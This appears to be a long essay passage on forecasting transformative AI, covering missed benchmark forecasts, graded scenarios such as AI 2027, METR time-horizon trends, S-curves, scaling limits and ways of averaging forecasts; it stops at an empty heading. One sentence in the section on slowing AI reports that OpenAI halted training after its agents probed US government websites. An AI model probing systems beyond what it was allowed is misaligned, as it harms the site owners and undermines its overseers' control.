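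The newest example comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. In a round that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. However, a reader pointed out that the score came from a subset of 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Two correct answers would have matched the forecast for 2026, so the forecast was off by three problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them.

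Cotra's report on computing power underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, according to an Astral Codex Ten retrospective quoted by a commenter on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The retrospective finds that Cotra came close on the price of computing and on companies' willingness to spend, but assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year makes a given amount of computing power about four times as useful, while 200% makes it 243 times as useful. Cotra had taken the 30% figure mainly from a paper on one easy image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the improvements.

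### Dates that moved before anything arrived

AI Impacts and Metaculus have moved their AGI dates earlier by decades. People often cite these revisions as evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress, but we don't yet know whether the original dates were wrong.

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving within 45 years, or by about 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023, and 2042 in December 2024. Almost all of the shift came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The date for automating every occupation also moved, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2098 in the latest.

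Metaculus forecasts moved further. According to 80,000 Hours, the site's users cut their average estimate for AGI from about 50 years away to about five within four years. More recently, the median for its "weakly general" question has moved later, from April 2027 to August 2028. If the time to arrival is lognormal with σ = 1, a forecaster whose median in July 2026 is August 2028 gives about a 15% chance of arrival by April 2027, compared with 50% in the earlier forecast.

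### Misses on the fast side

The founders of AI research were often far too optimistic. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. In 1965 Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The optimism lasted until about 1973, when a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to cut its support for the field.

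Forecasters have also overestimated how quickly recent AI would be put to use. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists, and Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the reading of images. In 2019 Elon Musk promised that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, but Tesla had none on the road that year.

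*AI 2027* is the best-documented case, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues filled it with numbers and have now graded it twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that progress on the measures they had predicted was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They had predicted that the best model would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but it scored 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

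The graders got 65% by averaging within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors' published graph did not match their model, so METR's time horizons were growing at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on which is used.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace its scenario predicted, and Kokotajlo now uses "about 75%". This is weak evidence that AI has sped up, because the group also changed which predictions it graded. It dropped those about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the SWE-bench miss, and those about computing power in late 2025. Some of the scenario's other events have not happened. The Chinese government doesn't seem to have merged its country's AI projects, and the group's largest error was predicting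 a rise in public concern, which its chosen survey still doesn't show.

Progress at 75% of the predicted pace is a modest error for a deliberately fast scenario. Newspapers exaggerated the error when the forecasters later published new medians. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, some compared the most likely date in the old forecast with the median in the new one.

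Two other forecasts of fast AI progress are due soon. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) judges three of its main predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to grade. Anthropic forecast powerful AI by early 2027, which is only months away. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*, Greenblatt gave that forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

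### Are the slow misses mostly about benchmarks?

Forecasters seem to underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how quickly people will use it. Patel makes a similar point, that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. If he is right, a correction based on past benchmark forecasts would suit forecasts of AGI better than forecasts of mass unemployment or explosive growth.

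The best test so far is a survey in which 421 people forecast, around the beginning of 2025, both kinds of result for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Question | Level when they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
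| SWE-bench Verified: software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

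Patel's remark holds for public concern but not for revenue. The forecasters were unusually bullish, with half of them expecting high-level machine intelligence by 2030, yet they predicted only about half the actual revenue. This was partly because they started from an outdated figure. The three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Even from that figure, the two- to threefold growth that many respondents assumed would have brought revenue to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

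The forecasters also underestimated one dangerous ability. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' biological, chemical and nuclear risk rating from medium to high in 2025, and it did.

The remark still holds for tasks that require dealing with many other people. *Hurtling through 2026* checks predictions about what AI agents would not manage. Its author can't tell whether an agent could plan a child's birthday party from start to finish, but thinks no agent is close to organising a 100-guest wedding with caterers, photographers and a seating chart. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress on technologies that have to be built. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.6 million. The actual figure was 0.01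 million.

Revenue shows that customers pay for AI sooner than forecasters expected, but they may pay long before they reorganise their work around it. On the evidence so far, any correction towards earlier dates should be larger for forecasts of what AI can do than for forecasts of when it will transform the economy.

### Were these questions picked because forecasters missed them?

People rarely write articles about forecasts that came true, so famous misses are a biased sample. Sets of predictions graded in full are fairer evidence. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. These figures don't show whether the wrong predictions overestimated or underestimated progress.

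By a rough count, AI progress was faster than forecast on nine of the 13 questions in Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey, and slower on two. It beat the forecast on three of Steinhardt's four benchmarks and fell short on the fourth, recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model. It also beat the forecast on all four of the tournament's AI questions above. Of the survey's five benchmarks, two came out well above the forecast, two were close to it and one was below. MATH and MMLU appear in both of the earlier contests, so there are only 11 separate benchmarks, but the tendency to underestimate progress is not just an effect of which misses became famous.

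Most of that lean comes from forecasts made in 2021 and 2022. Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022, after seeing the first year's misses. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, the results a year later fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU.

Checking forecasts early also creates a bias. A forecast that something will probably happen around 2030 can prove too slow at any time before then, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2030 has passed. Suppose forecasters make 100 perfectly calibrated forecasts, each with a five-year median and σ = 1. After one year, about five of the events will have happened, all in a fifth of the median time or less. Someone who looked only at those five would wrongly conclude that the forecasters were badly biased. The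 LiveCodeBench result is open to this objection, because its panel's other forecasts for 2030 have no outcome yet.

### Correcting a 20-year median

Suppose that three past events each arrived in half the forecast time. Someone who halves a 20-year median on that evidence assumes that the whole miss was a lasting bias and none of it luck. A more careful correction applies only part of it:

corrected median = 20 × 0.5^s, where s = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1/n)

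Here n is the number of independent questions in the record, and s is the share of the observed miss to treat as bias. The formula comes from two assumptions. The first is that luck can lengthen or shorten the wait on any single question by a typical factor of 2.7, as in a lognormal with σ = 1. The second is that, before seeing the record, the person thought forecasters might share a bias in either direction, with a typical factor of about 1.6.

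| Independent questions, all arriving in half the time | Corrected median | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 24% |
| 1 | 17 years | 29% |
| 3 | 15 years | 35% |
| 20 | 11 years | 45% |
| Unlimited | 10 years | 50% |

The cited questions are closer to one independent question than to three. MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Mathematical Olympiad all test how well language models handle text and reasoning, and larger, better-trained models raised all the scores together. By the superforecasters' probabilities, the chance of all four of the tournament's AI results would have been about 1 in 32,000 if the results were independent. If a single breakthrough would have produced all four, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, and the superforecasters would have made one bad forecast rather than four.

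Even a correction of the right size for benchmark forecasts might not apply to forecasts of AGI. A good short-term record also doesn't identify the people whose long-term views deserve trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A sharper comparison will come in 2030, the deadline for a tournament question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

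The direction of the correction also depends on whose forecast it is. The AI Futures Project's record, if it shows any bias, suggests that its dates are too early. At 75% of the predicted pace, a median wait of five years becomes 6.7 years, and the chance of arrival within ten years falls from 76% to 66% at σ = 1. Forecasters who give late dates have mostly underestimated progress, at least on benchmarks, so correcting both groups would bring them closer together. Many forecasters already shortened their timelines because of the surprises of 2022, so shortening them again for the same reason would count that evidence twice and overshoot. But the late-2025 LEAP forecast for programming suggests that some experts still haven't adjusted enough.

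### If forecasts keep getting shorter, why not shorten them now?

The AI Impacts median moved 18 years earlier over about two and a half years. If it kept moving at that rate, the median date would be the current year by about 2027. Few people would accept that extrapolation as a forecast, but it is fair to ask why anyone who expects to shorten their timeline again next year doesn't shorten it now.

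The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the same problem in a 2023 essay about the risk of an AI catastrophe. A person who reasons consistently can often predict the direction in which new evidence will move a probability, but the average of the possible future probabilities must equal today's. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election is also 99% sure of becoming slightly more confident when they read the result. The 1% chance of dropping to zero exactly balances that likely gain.

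A consistent forecaster should give at most a 1-in-x chance that one of their probabilities will become x times larger, so a person at 5% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 50%. In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast put AGI 50 years away, which with σ = 1 implied about a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. Four years later, the median was five years away, which implied a 50% chance by the same date, about 12 times as high. A single consistent forecaster should have given such a change at most a 1-in-12 chance. With σ = 1.5, the 2020 figure is 13% and the limit is about one in four. The users of 2020 were therefore either too confident or very surprised, though the people forecasting on the site also changed over those years.

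Repeatedly shortening timelines can still be reasonable. Carlsmith gives an example, which he credits to Grace, of passengers in a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there isn't one, a sign after one mile will say so. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being large enough to kill the passengers. They should put their chance of dying at 8% now and expect to raise it to 10% when no sign appears, even though they will probably survive.

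AI timelines can behave in the same way if the main doubt is whether progress will stall. Suppose a forecaster thinks progress has an 80% chance of continuing in each of the next three years. The forecaster puts the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2036 at 54% if progress continues through all three years and 5% if it stalls at any point, which makes today's figure about 30%. The figure rises to 36% after one good year, 44% after two and 54% after three. There is about a 51% chance that the forecaster will raise it three times in a row, and none of those increases is a mistake, because a stall in any year would have cut the figure to 5%.

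The median date does not follow the same rule as the probability. If the median is five years away and σ = 1, two years without arrival or other news move it about 1.3 years later, because the early dates have been ruled out. This may explain part of the move to later dates on Metaculus's weaker question. The median moves earlier only in response to other news, so the shortening in the surveys is more informative than an equal lengthening would have been.

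Forecasters who follow the evidence should sometimes move their dates earlier and sometimes later. Kokotajlo's group moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reminded readers that the group had said it would be "updating in both directions". The median forecast in the AI Impacts surveys has moved earlier in every round, but different researchers answer each time, so the trend doesn't mean that any one of them was inconsistent.

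Anyone can check their own forecast the same way. Someone who puts the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 30%, but is 90% sure of putting it at 35% or more in a year, is being inconsistent. Even if the figure fell to zero in the remaining 10% of cases, the average would be at least 31.5%, so the forecast should already be at least that high.

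## What happens to the forecast if current trends level off?

Most forecasts of early arrival assume that AI keeps improving at about its recent pace, or faster once it helps with its own research. The forecaster in the stall example put the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2036 at 54% if progress continued and 5% if it stalled. Those figures are illustrative, but a real forecaster also has to estimate how likely a stall is and how likely transformative AI would still be after one.

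### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote that he would not be surprised if language models surpassed human experts within five years, or if they just became cheaper and better in ordinary ways without upending the world order. He expected something in between.

People who treat growth as the default can point out that progress has continued through several changes of method. Developers first made models larger, then trained them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and then gave them more time to reason and software that helps them work through many steps. Anyone who expects growth to stop in a particular year needs a reason for picking that year.

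Lindy's law, a rough rule of thumb, gives a trend that has lasted *a* years a chance of *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*) of lasting *t* more. METR's time horizons have been growing since 2019, about seven years, so by this rule they would have a 58% chance of growing for another five.

The opposing case starts from what the growth uses up. Developers have been multiplying the computing power, money and data behind AI much faster than the world economy grows, and they can't do that forever. Growth of this kind usually follows an S-curve. The simplest S-curve is the logistic. If x is the present level, K is the ceiling, and E is the level that pure exponential growth from the same beginning would have reached by now, then:

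x = E ÷ (1 + E/K)

(E − x) ÷ E = x/K

When a logistic curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it is that same percentage below the exponential it follows early on. It is 1% below the exponential at 1% of the ceiling, 10% below at 10%, and 50% below at 50%.

Measurements of AI are too rough to reveal a 10% gap between an S-curve and an exponential. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. With that much uncertainty, a single measurement would not rule out the exponential's value until the gap exceeded 50%, when AI would already be past the curve's midpoint. A trend fitted to many models is more precise, but at a tenth of the ceiling, a four-month doubling time would have lengthened only to 4.4 months, and published estimates of the doubling time differ by more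 than that. With a four-month initial doubling time, the gap would widen from 10% to 50% in about 13 months, which leaves little warning before the midpoint.

METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not fit a logistic curve to its data because, with only the left side of the curve to work from, small differences in the data can give wildly different ceilings. METR did test a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, on models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than either. It has also seen no sign of growth slowing, but that would be true of both an exponential and a logistic curve still far below its ceiling.

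### The trends in late 2026

To measure a time horizon, METR first estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to an AI system's successes and failures on those tasks. The horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the system would succeed half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon can succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

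GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months. Estimates of the doubling time vary with the period and models covered. METR (2026) published several when it introduced its current task set, Time Horizon 1.1. The AI Futures Project has since estimated 4 to 4.5 months. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), estimated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds four times out of five.

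| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original trend, 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 4 to 4.5 months | 6 to 8 times |
| AI Security Institute, May 2026, 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 7 times |

The 89-day doubling time is probably a little too short. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

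The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and now grow about tenfold a year. The author expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. Developers could increase spending on it very quickly while that share was small by moving computing power from other uses, but once the share is large, that spending can grow only about as fast as total computing spending. Even so, the author thinks the current rate suggests a median of about three years to AGI.

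METR's data can't yet show whether the trend is levelling off. The page reporting Claude Mythos Preview's horizon warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. When METR released Time Horizon 1.1, the newest models already failed few of its tasks, and METR's February progress report (METR, 2026) called it nearly saturated. According to Metavert, the last logged update as of 6 October was from 8 May. A test that is too easy can also make progress look like an S-curve, because scores stop rising once models can pass all the tasks, even if their abilities keep growing.

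The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The last increase is about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's average of about 14 since September 2024, so the index shows no slowdown. As with the time horizon, though, no one knows what score would correspond to transformative AI.

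### From 16 hours to a work year

One possible threshold is a task that takes a person a full work year, about 2,000 hours. That is 125 times 16 hours, or just under seven doublings.

| Doubling time | Time for seven doublings | Date, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months | early 2028 |
| 4 months | 28 months | September 2028 |
| 7 months | 49 months | June 2030 |

All three dates fall well before the end of 2036. A date after 2036 would require the doubling time to average more than 18 months.

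However, a 2,000-hour horizon might not be enough. METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. It measures AI against people new to a project, such as freelancers, not professionals who know it well. The tasks come from a few technical fields. The tasks also have clear goals that a computer can score, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

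Suppose AI's time horizon on the hardest necessary tasks is a thousandth of its horizon on METR's tasks. AI would then need ten more doublings, or 17 in all, to reach a work year on those hardest tasks. It would get there in January 2032 if each doubling took four months, and in April 2036 if each took seven. So under steady growth, transformative AI could still arrive within the decade despite a very large lag, though the slower pace leaves almost no time for delays.

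If progress follows an S-curve, the forecast depends mostly on whether the ceiling lies above or below the level that transformative AI requires, and nobody knows either number. With four-month doublings and a ceiling of 20,000 hours, AI reaches 2,000 hours less than three weeks later than it would on the exponential. With a ceiling of 4,000 hours, the delay is four months, and with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, AI never reaches 2,000.

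The faster trend also has a shorter record than the slower one. The seven-month doubling time has held for seven years, so by Lindy's law it has a 63% chance of lasting the 49 months required. The four-month doubling time goes back only to about 2024, so it has roughly an even chance of lasting the 28 months required.

### What could end the trends?

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) examined how far electric power, chip manufacturing, data supply, and signal delays between chips within a data centre would limit the growth of training runs. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest limits. Such a run would be about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, as big a jump as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

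Such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so money becomes a limit at about the same time. A company that spends $1 billion on a training run and triples the amount every year reaches $81 billion after four years and $729 billion after six. Ord argues that some of the past growth was also a one-off gain from redirecting existing chip factories towards AI. After that, more chips require new factories, which take years to build. One commenter on Steven Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) expects computing growth to slow by 2030 or 2032 for this reason.

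If budgets stop growing, cheaper hardware still adds some computing power. Another commenter estimates that the cost of a given training run will fall from about $200,000 to about $30,000 in five years. At that rate, a fixed budget buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, compared with the growth of about 3.7 times a year that Epoch AI's projection implies between GPT-4 and 2030.

Training data could run short earlier. Developers have already trained on much of the text that people have written, and another year of books and scientific papers adds little. Reinforcement learning gets around the shortage where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Ord doubts that it will work as well elsewhere, because an AI learning to run a café profitably this way, for example, would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

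Ord also argues that reinforcement learning makes poor use of extra computing power, because most of its gains come from letting models think for longer, which makes each use more expensive. In a 2026 forum discussion of his work, he wrote that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

People could also slow AI on purpose. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. By 25 September it had stopped training its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. Amodei called on the whole industry to pace development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. But President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported on 29 September.

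A pause of a few weeks hardly affects a ten-year forecast, since two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month doubling time. A long moratorium would matter much more. A lognormal with a twelve-year median and σ = 1, which is close to Ord's forecast, gives a 43% chance of transformative AI within ten years. A moratorium that stopped all progress for two of those years would lower the chance to 34%, and a five-year moratorium would lower it to 19%. The real effect could be smaller, because companies might keep accumulating chips and advance quickly once the ban ended. It could also be larger if governments acted only when AI looked dangerously close, since the ban would then take effect in the scenarios where transformative AI would otherwise have arrived early.

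### Why would a slowdown around 2030 put most of the probability before it?

If the drivers of AI progress can't keep growing at their present rate much beyond 2030, the years until then are unusually important, because developers will try many new scales of computing power in quick succession before growth slows and much more slowly afterward.

Suppose that, starting at the end of 2026, computing power adjusted for better algorithms grows tenfold every year until a slowdown begins, and tenfold every three years after that. Suppose also that each tenfold increase has a 10% chance of producing transformative AI if the earlier ones have not.

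| | No slowdown | Slowdown from 2031 | Slowdown from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 34% | 34% | 19% |
| Chance by the end of 2036 | 65% | 47% | 34% |
| Chance in 2031–2036 if it has not arrived by then | 47% | 19% | 19% |

If growth slows from 2031, nearly three-quarters of the ten-year probability falls in the first four years, compared with about half if growth continues. The share is higher because the slowdown lowers the probability of arrival in later years and leaves the probability before 2031 unchanged.

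Expecting a slowdown raises the probability of transformative AI before 2031 only if the forecaster keeps the ten-year total fixed. Someone who spreads a 47% chance over the decade at a constant annual rate gives 22% by the end of 2030. If they then allow for a slowdown but keep the 47%, the 22% rises to 34%. A forecaster who had not yet allowed for a slowdown should normally lower the ten-year total. If Ord is right that the slowing starts around 2027, the total should fall further, and so should the probability for the early years.

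The example assumes that discoveries come from increases in computing power. They may instead depend on the amount available, because researchers with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments every year, even if the number of chips stops growing. In that case, the annual chance would stay high after 2030 instead of dropping. However, three or four failed steps would be evidence that each step is less promising than it seemed, which would lower the later chances.

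### What chance remains after a stall?

A commenter on Byrnes's essay, apparently Greenblatt, argued that the chance of AGI over the next decade would be about 20% even if the current wave of progress fizzled, depending on how it fizzled. The argument starts from the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, which the commenter puts very roughly at 3 × 10²³ operations. A training run of that size cost around $200,000 when the comment appeared in 2025, so a laboratory with $1 billion could do 5,000 of them, or about 33,000 if each cost $30,000. If intelligence needs roughly as much computation as a person uses while growing up, researchers can now afford to look for the right method by experiment.

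Cotra's report projected, according to a summary on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, that AI models would probably match the human brain in size for the first time within about a decade. If models kept growing and becoming more efficient as the report estimated, even its highest estimates of the computation required for transformative AI would probably be affordable this century.

The commenter did not think this reasoning alone could justify much more than 25% within ten years, but considered it substantial in combination with language models, since a new method could build on them. In the same discussion, Greenblatt estimated that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that language models will have been the main route to it, which leaves about 35% for other routes.

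A reader, Cole Wyeth, objected that the success of language models is the only reason people expect AGI so soon. Neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's central algorithm, if there is one. If language models fizzle, their earlier success does not show that researchers are one simple insight away. He suspected that people who expect AGI within a decade or so, whatever happens to the current wave, were relying on earlier reasoning that nobody had reconsidered. I think this objection is strong, because cheap experiments help only if researchers have some idea which ones to try.

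Wyeth also asked why the yardstick should be a human lifetime and not the much larger computation that evolution performed. The commenter replied that evolution was extremely inefficient, and Wyeth answered that it also had far more data than a single lifetime provides. They agreed that both deserve some weight. The logarithmic midpoint between a lifetime's computation and Davidson's evolutionary figure of 10⁴¹ operations is about 2 × 10³², which would cost around $17 trillion at $30,000 per lifetime. The argument therefore works only if the true requirement is fairly close to the lifetime figure.

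Greenblatt expects the first AI systems that use a new method to be inefficient, needing perhaps 1,000 times as much computing as a person does to match top experts. At the 2025 price, that would cost about $200 million, which a large laboratory could afford.

Another commenter doubted that counting operations is the right way to compare chips with brains. Brains have vast numbers of connections, and chips are much worse at passing signals between distant parts than at arithmetic. The commenter suggested that it might take 5,000 modern chips to match one brain in connections used per second. That number came from a chatbot and the commenter had not checked it, but the communication limit is a real difficulty. If chips are thousands of times less capable than their operation counts indicate, the experiments are not yet cheap.

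GPT-3's training in 2020 used about as much computation as the lifetime estimate, and developers have not reached AGI since. This does not refute the commenter's claim, which concerns the price of many experiments rather than the first run of that size. But the claim is hard to reconcile with Davidson's model, which gives only about a 3% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run grows just tenfold by then.

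Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* reaches a higher figure without estimating the brain's computation. It applies Lindy's law to the wait for the next big advance, and gives a 25% chance of one as large as language models within three years and of one as large as deep learning within five. Deep learning is about 16 years old on this count, so the same rule gives a 38% chance of a comparable advance within ten years. If that advance then needed five years of development, it would have to come within five years to produce AGI in the decade. The chance of that is about 24%, assuming a single advance is enough. The post argues that even if the easy discoveries are already gone, fields usually gain researchers over time, which keeps the gap between advances roughly constant. That depends on continued funding, and a stall might drive investors and researchers away.

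The forecast also depends on why progress stalls. If governments halted training, the computing power and the ideas would remain, and progress could resume. If models stopped improving despite more computing power, that would be evidence that today's methods lack something important. Even then, companies would keep adopting existing systems, but that alone would probably not transform the economy. Patel estimated in June 2025 that if AI progress stopped completely, less than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear, because the systems could not learn on the job. AI that stalled later, at a higher level, would presumably replace more.

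The commenter's 20% is therefore plausible but seems high for a stall in which funding also collapses, and about 5% to 10% fits that case better. In the stall example, raising the chance that remains after a stall from 5% to 10% would lift the forecast for the end of 2036 from 30% to 33%, and raising it to 20% would lift the forecast to 37%. The chance that progress stalls at all matters more. If each of the three years had a 90% chance of continued progress instead of 80%, the forecast would be 41% even if only 5% remained after a stall.

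## Does the argument assume short timelines from the start?

The average of several forecasts can't be higher than the highest of them. Critics of the argument from broad uncertainty therefore object that it gives a substantial ten-year probability only if at least one of the input forecasts already does. They are right, but every forecast depends on its inputs, so this is a problem only if the inputs favour early arrival without good evidence. Such a bias could come from the definition of the event, the shape of the probability curve, the trust placed in trends, the choice of experts, the averaging rule, or leaving out people who expect AGI to take centuries.

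### Changing the weights

The illustrative mixture gave equal weight to forecasts of 70%, 25% and 2% for the end of 2036, which produced 32%. A critic might think equal weights favor people who expect transformative AI soon too much. With weights of 5%, 25% and 70%, the total is 3.5 + 6.25 + 1.4, or about 11%. With weights of 1%, 9% and 90%, it is 0.7 + 2.25 + 1.8, or about 5%.

In both of these reruns, the 25% forecast contributes more than the 70% forecast, so dismissing Kokotajlo and those who think like him is not enough to get a low total. If the 70% forecast has no weight, the total falls below 10% only when the 25% forecast has less than about 35% of the weight. Someone can forecast about 25% without being enthusiastic about AI. LeCun's 2024 remark about his own research plan implied 15–20%, and Erdil's median of 2045 implied about 30%.

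### Two ways to average

Taking the simple average assumes that exactly one of the three forecasts is the right one to rely on. Someone who gives each forecast a one-in-three chance of being the right one has to accept the 32% average to be consistent.

Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds for 70%, 25% and 2% are 2.33, 0.333 and 0.0204. Multiplying them and taking the cube root gives 0.251, which converts to a probability of 0.251 ÷ 1.251, or about 20%. This rule treats the forecasts as imperfect estimates of a single quantity, with errors that are as likely to multiply the odds by some factor as to divide them by it. If all the forecasters learn the same fact and agree on how strongly it favours early arrival, they get the same answer whether they adjust their forecasts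 before averaging or adjust the average afterwards. With the simple average, the weights have to change as well, because the fact also favours some forecasters over others.

| Weights on 70% / 25% / 2% | Simple average | Geometric average of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 32% | 20% |
| 5 / 25 / 70 | 11% | 5% |
| 1 / 9 / 90 | 5% | 3% |

The simple and geometric averages differ most when somebody is nearly certain. If the lowest forecast were 0.01% (Bouchard's upper limit) instead of 2%, the equal-weight simple average would stay at about 32%, but the geometric average would drop from 20% to 4%. A forecast of exactly zero would make the geometric average zero, however many people disagreed. A forecast near 100% also moves the geometric average more. If the 70% forecast became 99.9%, the geometric average would rise to 65% and the simple average to only 42%.

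The claim that one credible high forecast keeps the combined probability from being tiny therefore depends on taking a simple average. If a 70% forecast gets 20% of the weight and a 0.01% forecast gets the rest, the simple average is 14% and the geometric average is 0.07%.

Whether the simple or the geometric average is better depends on why the forecasters disagree. Suppose a traveller finds two railway timetables and can't tell which is in force. Under one there is a 70% chance of a train within the hour, and under the other there is almost none. The chance of a train is then about 35%, which is the simple average, whereas the geometric average would be 1.5%. Forecasters who expect AI soon and those who don't disagree mostly about whether current methods lead to AGI. One side is wrong about that, just as one timetable is not in force, so the simple average fits their case better. If forecasters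 instead agreed on what the evidence meant and differed only through errors of judgement, the geometric average would be the safer choice.

### Is the threshold too easy?

An easy definition of AGI would make early arrival likely whatever the evidence. The Metaculus definition has this weakness, since a company could meet most of its conditions by training one model on a few narrow tasks. But the highest forecast in the mixture, Kokotajlo's 76% by January 2037, is for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

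A more likely mistake is to forecast AGI and then report the result as a forecast of transformative AI. If the three figures in the mixture described AGI, and AGI that arrived before the end of 2036 had only a 50% chance of changing the world by then, the chance of transformative AI would be 16% instead of 32%. Defining the event precisely would correct the mistake, but the chance would still be 16%.

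### A curve that reaches infinity

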